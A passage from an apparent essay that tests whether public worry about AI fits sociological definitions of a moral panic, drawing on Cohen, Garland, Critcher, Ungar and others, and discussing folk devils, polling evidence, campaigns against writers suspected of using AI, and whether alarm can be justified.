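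If Ungar is right, any large technological risk might produce scattered blame and lasting worry, whether or not people are overreacting. That would make two findings that count against a moral panic, as Goode and Ben-Yehuda defined it, less informative. Worry about AI has only partly met the test for hostility, and Pew's measure of that worry has stayed high for three years. These findings would show what kind of threat people think AI is, but would be poor evidence that their worry is reasonable.

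Power may also protect the accused from becoming folk devils. In an introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972), Cohen examines the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager killed by white youths in London in 1993. An official inquiry found institutional racism in the police, and the case had many ingredients of a moral panic. Cohen thinks it never became one partly because the police were too powerful to serve as folk devils. They could deny or play down the criticism, and conservative newspapers defended them. He adds that the case lacked a victim with whom the wider public would identify, and that there was no agreement that the problem extended beyond the police.

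In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues describe a similar dispute about bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Some sociologists count bankers among the new folk devils, but Critcher considers them too deeply embedded in the existing order for a campaign against them to last. AI companies have comparable advantages, including the American president's support for data centres. The absence of a national villain may therefore reflect the industry's power as much as the public's restraint. Cohen's point about victims suggests that harm to children from chatbots could change this, because those children would attract sympathy across society in a way that an artist who loses commissions may not.

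Ungar's contrast is too sharp. Cavanagh tested it on British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both patterns at once. The paedophile in the chatroom was an obvious folk devil, but newspapers also blamed internet providers and governments. In August 1996 The Observer singled out two people, one of them a director of an internet company, as "key links in the international paedophile chain". Journalists often raised the alarm at first, then official sources such as the police became prominent in the coverage, and later pressure groups became more important. Large technological risks can therefore acquire villains, so the shortage of AI villains is still relevant to whether the worry is a moral panic.

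Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports another of Ungar's complaints, that researchers treat news coverage or new laws as a substitute for evidence of public concern. This complaint applies more to the drug scare than to worry about AI. Part of the case for consensus about drugs is a vote of 393 to 16 in the House of Representatives, which shows what politicians thought or felt safe saying. The evidence for agreement about AI comes mainly from polls of the public.

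### Moral unease and wider symptoms

Garland argues that the five criteria omit two essential features of Cohen's concept: the moral side of the reaction, including the soul-searching that accompanies it, and the belief that the threat is a symptom of something larger. Garland's example is the British response to a series of fatal shootings of teenagers in London in 2007. A Conservative politician linked the killings to binge drinking, obesity, poor language skills and a "collapse of authority", while Tony Blair, the prime minister, insisted that they were not a metaphor for British society. In a poll, 80% of voters partly blamed gun culture on family breakdown and lack of discipline at home.

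Some worry about AI reflects wider objections to modern life. Many people treat AI as a symptom of the power of technology billionaires or of an economy that offers little to the young. Concern that chatbots make people lazy or less creative is partly about how people ought to live. Fear that an AI system will escape control and kill people is different, because someone with no objection to modern life could share it.

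The polls can't separate these reactions. A person who is "more concerned than excited" may fear an accident, disapprove of machine-made art or distrust the companies. If Garland is right, the 14-point jump in 2023 shows that worry rose, but not that moral alarm did. To measure moral alarm, pollsters would have to ask whether people think using AI is wrong as well as whether they think it is dangerous.

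Garland's two features are easiest to see in the campaign against writers suspected of using AI. The accusers treat using AI as cheating, and many see it as a sign of a wider decline in the arts. The campaign also resembles what Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, calls a participatory panic, in which ordinary social media users expose and punish wrongdoers without waiting for newspapers or officials. The punishments Walsh lists include harassment and job loss.

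Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for moral panics in a single part of society, which would change how the evidence on consensus is read. A test that requires majorities in most political parties and generations works for judging national opinion, but it will miss a panic among novelists and their readers. There may be a small moral panic about the use of AI in literature inside a much larger body of worry that is not one.

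### Can a panic be justified?

According to David and colleagues, Cohen later came to think that there could be "good" moral panics. In his view, the public usually cares too little about matters such as torture, genocide, corporate crime and environmental damage, and campaigners might reasonably try to stir up alarm about them. Critcher regards a good moral panic as a contradiction in terms. Garland sympathises with Cohen's aim but thinks the word "panic" hinders it by implying an overreaction.

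Accepting Cohen's view would change one's judgement of the campaigners more than of the public. Weiss-Blatt's account of well-funded organisations spreading fear of extinction would still describe moral entrepreneurs, but it would be a criticism only if the fear was unfounded. The extinction statement of 2023 and the employees' letter of 2026 could both be attempts to start a good moral panic. But "moral panic" would then mean little more than a surge of moral concern, and the dispute over AI would be as open as before. People who use the term about AI nearly always mean that others are overreacting, so it is clearer to keep disproportionality in the definition and find another name for justified alarm.

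Sociologists have no agreed name for a reaction that is in proportion to the danger. Garland points out that Cohen's work covers moral panic at one extreme and denial at the other, but has no category for anything in between that is about right. Denial, in Cohen's sense, includes admitting that something is happening while explaining away its importance, and it may describe some of the evidence on AI better than panic does. In a poll by The Argument, a quarter of American voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their two most important issues. These voters were not panicking, because either they were reacting too little to a danger they believed in, or they did not mean what they said and the poll overstated their fear.
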